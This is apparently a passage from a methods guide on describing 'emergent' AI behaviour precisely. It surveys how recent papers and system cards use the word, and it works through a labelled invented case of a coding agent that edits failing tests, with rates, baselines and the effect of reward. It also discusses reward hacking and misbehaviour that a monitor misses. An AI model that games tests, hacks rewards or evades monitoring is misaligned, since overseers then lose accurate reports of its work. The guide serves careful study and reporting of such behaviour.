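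1. Describe the behaviour in neutral words. Readers can check "the agent edited the test" against a record of the run. "The agent cheated" adds a judgement, and "the agent tried to fool its user" adds a motive.

2. Give the model, the prompt, the tools and the number of runs. Include the software around the model, because a new behaviour may come from that. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that academic studies of emergence often keep this software fixed and change only the scale. Outside such studies, someone may find a better way to use a model that is already on sale, and its users then suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

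3. Give the rate with its uncertainty, and explain what counted. In their work on insecure code, Betley and colleagues discarded answers that the judge scored below 50 out of 100 for coherence, and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. They also published the judge's instructions, which include the sentence "I am worried it might be harmful for humans". Gupta and colleagues warn that leading phrases like this may bias a judge, and readers can only consider that possibility if they can see the wording.

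4. Give the baseline, with the same prompt, tools and scoring, and enough runs for a zero to mean something.

5. State which of the five claims the evidence supports and which it doesn't address. For example, "We tested only two models, so we don't know whether the change was abrupt."

6. List the explanations tested and those still open. Wei and colleagues did this in 2022. They warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement, and measured the loss on six tasks. It improved even among small models whose scores were close to guessing. They still thought scoring was "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because abilities also appeared suddenly on classification tasks. Schaeffer and his co-authors later argued that multiple-choice scoring can create jumps there too, but anyone who had read the whole of the 2022 paper already knew the main objection.

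7. Choose a name, if the description is too long to repeat.

### How recent documents use the word

Definitions of "emergent" differ even between documents published in the same year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research for policymakers, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses ways AI could cause a catastrophe. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own internal states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduces one of those models, Claude Mythos Preview. The table compares the wording of these four documents with that of two discussed earlier.

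| Source | Wording | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Capabilities that "arise unexpectedly during training and are hard to predict, even with full information" | Surprise |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Strategies that designers "did not explicitly encode or anticipate" | Surprise, or something weaker than no-training |
| *Agentic Large Language Models* | Capabilities absent from smaller models that "appear suddenly" past a threshold | Scale and jump |
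| Lindsey | "Emergent" in the title, but no criterion for it in the section on definitions | Unclear |
| Anthropic | "A striking leap in scores", without the word "emergent" | Possibly jump |
| Betley and colleagues | A "distinct category of phase-transition" during training | Jump, besides the three claims in their note on the name |

It is hard to show that an ability meets the definition by Bengio and colleagues, because someone with full information about the training would have to try to predict the ability and find it difficult. Outsiders rarely have that information. The definition also doesn't mention model size. If a developer correctly forecasts an ability that only its largest model will have, the ability is emergent by Wei and colleagues' one-line definition but not by this one.

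Bengio and colleagues apply "emergent" only to capabilities. They define misalignment separately, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. "Emergent misalignment" therefore doesn't fit their definition of "emergent", however surprising the finding was.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is clearer than most documents about what it doesn't claim. It uses "emergent" without assuming an abrupt change or "a new form of agency". The weak point of its definition is the "or", which lets a behaviour qualify merely because programmers didn't explicitly encode it. That is true of almost everything a neural network does, so even a strategy that everyone anticipated could count as emergent.

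Lindsey is far more careful with the term "introspective awareness" than with "emergent". He requires a model's description of its internal state to be accurate, and to change if the state changes. The model must not infer the state from its own earlier output, and it must register the state internally before describing it. Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for the last requirement. In one experiment, he added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at the most suitable layer and strength. He also ran trials with nothing injected.

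The finding is well defined, and readers could check it just as easily without "emergent" in the title. Lindsey told VentureBeat that he hadn't expected models to have the ability, "at least not without it being explicitly trained in", which suggests a surprise claim. In the paper he also writes that such abilities may emerge alongside other improvements in models, which is closer to a scale claim, though he cautions that the trends across models are complex. According to Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025), he avoided "self-awareness" because of its science-fiction connotations, and Anthropic had no results showing that its models were becoming self-aware. He could also have asked what "emergent" connotes and whether his results supported it.

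Leaving out the word "emergent" doesn't make a claim precise, either. A "striking leap" between one release and the next may only mean that the company tested no models in between. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security-related tasks and that its skill at hacking arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic had claimed only that it didn't explicitly train the model for these abilities. Training a model to correct code probably exposes it to many security flaws and their fixes, so Anthropic's claim could be true even if the article's is false.

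Some recent safety documents supply much of the information on the list without using the label. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and reports how it handles harmful requests with and without a system prompt. The model did better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service, so readers can tell that some of its good behaviour there depends on the prompt. A business using the model without those instructions shouldn't expect quite the same behaviour.

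OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This sentence gives a sample size and a baseline but no rate, so readers can't tell whether the difference could be due to chance. If Sol had 1,000 flags and Astra 500, chance could not plausibly explain it. If they had 10 and 5, two equally well-behaved models would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time. OpenAI also discloses that Astra's misbehaviour is harder for a monitor to detect than Sol's, so some of the drop in flags could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

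### An invented case: the agent that edits the test

All the details of this case are invented. A company gives a coding agent 200 different bugs, one per run. Each bug comes with a failing test, a short program that checks whether the code works. The prompt is "Make the failing test pass", and the agent can change any file. In 14 runs, it edits the test instead of fixing the code. That is 7%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%. The previous model does this in none of its 200 runs. The company drafts this sentence:

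> Our new model shows emergent cheating, a behaviour absent from its predecessor.

Someone should read the 14 records before anyone calls the behaviour cheating, because editing a test is the right thing to do if the test is wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an unexpected strategy may be acceptable, and that an unexpected action doesn't prove that a system has acquired a different objective. The company's reviewers find that all 14 tests were correct, so the agent left real bugs in place. But in five of the runs the agent told the user that it had changed the test, so those runs are hard to call cheating.

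The word "absent" depends on the baseline. Zero cases in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The company therefore gives the older model another 2,000 bugs from the same collection, and it edits the test in 9 of them. That is 0.45%, with an interval of about 0.2% to 0.9%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases in 200 runs is:

(1 − 0.0045)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41

So the company had about a 41% chance of seeing no test edits from a model that does sometimes make them. "Absent before" has to become "rarer before". The new model still edits tests about 16 times as often, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 35 times. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If most of the 14 cases came from near-identical bugs in one program, the uncertainty would be greater.

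The next possible cause is the prompt, which includes a request for a passing test but no instruction against editing it. When the company adds "Do not edit the tests" and runs the new model on another 200 bugs, the model edits only one test. So the agent usually obeys a clear instruction, and the company can tell its customers to include one. But both models received the original prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why the new model edits tests more often.

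The last thing to check is the training, which developers can do themselves. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, for example, has sections on evaluating training environments and monitoring training data. In the invented case, engineers find that the reinforcement learning software gave the full reward whenever the tests passed. The software had locked the test files while the previous model was in training, but somebody left them open for the new one. The engineers also find edited tests among the outputs that earned the full reward. Nobody wanted this, but the company can no longer claim that it didn't train the model to edit tests.

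To learn how much the rewards contributed, the company would have to train the new model again with the files locked. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also gives a reason to check for misaligned behaviour other than test editing. It studied reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in ways the developers didn't intend. In training runs where models learned to do this, other misaligned behaviour increased at about the same time, but it didn't increase in runs where they never learned it.

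The researchers didn't assign runs to these two groups, so this comparison alone can't prove that reward hacking caused the increase. They also trained some models with prompts that presented hacking as acceptable, and these were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack. The teaching version of the insecure-code experiment had a similar result. The invented company should therefore test its new model for other misconduct before treating the problem as merely a nuisance for programmers.

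None of the five claims is left to support "emergent". The two models differ in their training as well as any difference in size, so the company can't make a scale claim. It has two data points, which can't show a jump, and it has no record of what anyone expected. The rewards contradict the no-training claim, and each agent worked alone. The corrected paragraph reads:

> Our new model edited the failing test instead of fixing the code in 14 of 200 runs (7%, 95% interval 4% to 11%). Each run used a different bug, the prompt "Make the failing test pass" and an agent that could change any file. All 14 tests were correct, and the agent told the user about the edit in five of those runs. The previous model also did this under the same conditions, but less often, in 9 of 2,000 runs (0.45%, interval 0.2% to 0.9%). When we added "Do not edit the tests" to the prompt, the new model edited a test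 in one of 200 runs. Its training rewarded some outputs that edited tests, while the previous model could not edit tests in training. We suspect that these rewards contributed, but we have not retrained the model without them. We did not test whether the behaviour depends on model size or appeared abruptly, and nobody recorded a forecast of it.

This is much longer than the draft, and a journalist will want one sentence. "The new model edited failing tests in 7% of runs, against 0.45% for the previous one" is about as short as the draft, and readers can check it.

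The company can call the behaviour "test editing" for now. If it retrains the model with the files locked and the behaviour falls back to its old rate, it could call the problem goal misspecification. Bengio and colleagues use that term for an objective that is an imperfect proxy for what the developer intended. The term implies a particular cause, so the company should wait for the evidence before using it.

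### Questions for a referee or journalist

Referees can start with the assumptions behind a claim. *Large Language Models and Emergence* lists several that researchers make when they call a sharp improvement or an untrained ability emergent. They assume that the ability is new and general, that the model isn't using memorised data or a shortcut, that simpler models lack it, and that nobody would have expected it from the training data and the model's size. Together with the checks for each claim, these lead to a short list of questions:

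- What did the model do, and can I read the full record of a typical run as well as the most striking one?
- How many runs were there, and who or what decided which ones counted?
- How many runs did the comparison model get, and how common could the behaviour be without showing up in them?
- Which of the five claims does "emergent" make here, and which result supports it?
- Does the behaviour continue when the prompt clearly forbids it?
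- Who searched the training data and rewards, and what were they unable to see?
- Did anyone write down a prediction before the experiment?
- If I delete "emergent" from the sentence, what information is lost?

Journalists often won't get answers about training data or rewards. They can then write "the company says it did not train the model to do this" and add that nobody outside the company has checked.

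Answering the last question often shows that the word "emergent" can be cut. It should stay in titles, quotations and established names. It can also stay where a writer has evidence for one of the claims and states that claim in the same sentence. For a jump claim, the evidence could be a sharp change in a continuous measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites such changes within single training runs, both in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

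The word "emergent" fits best in interaction claims, where it keeps its older meaning. For example, a writer could say, "The groups developed an emergent convention: all 24 agents came to use the same letter, although an agent making its first move showed no preference for it."
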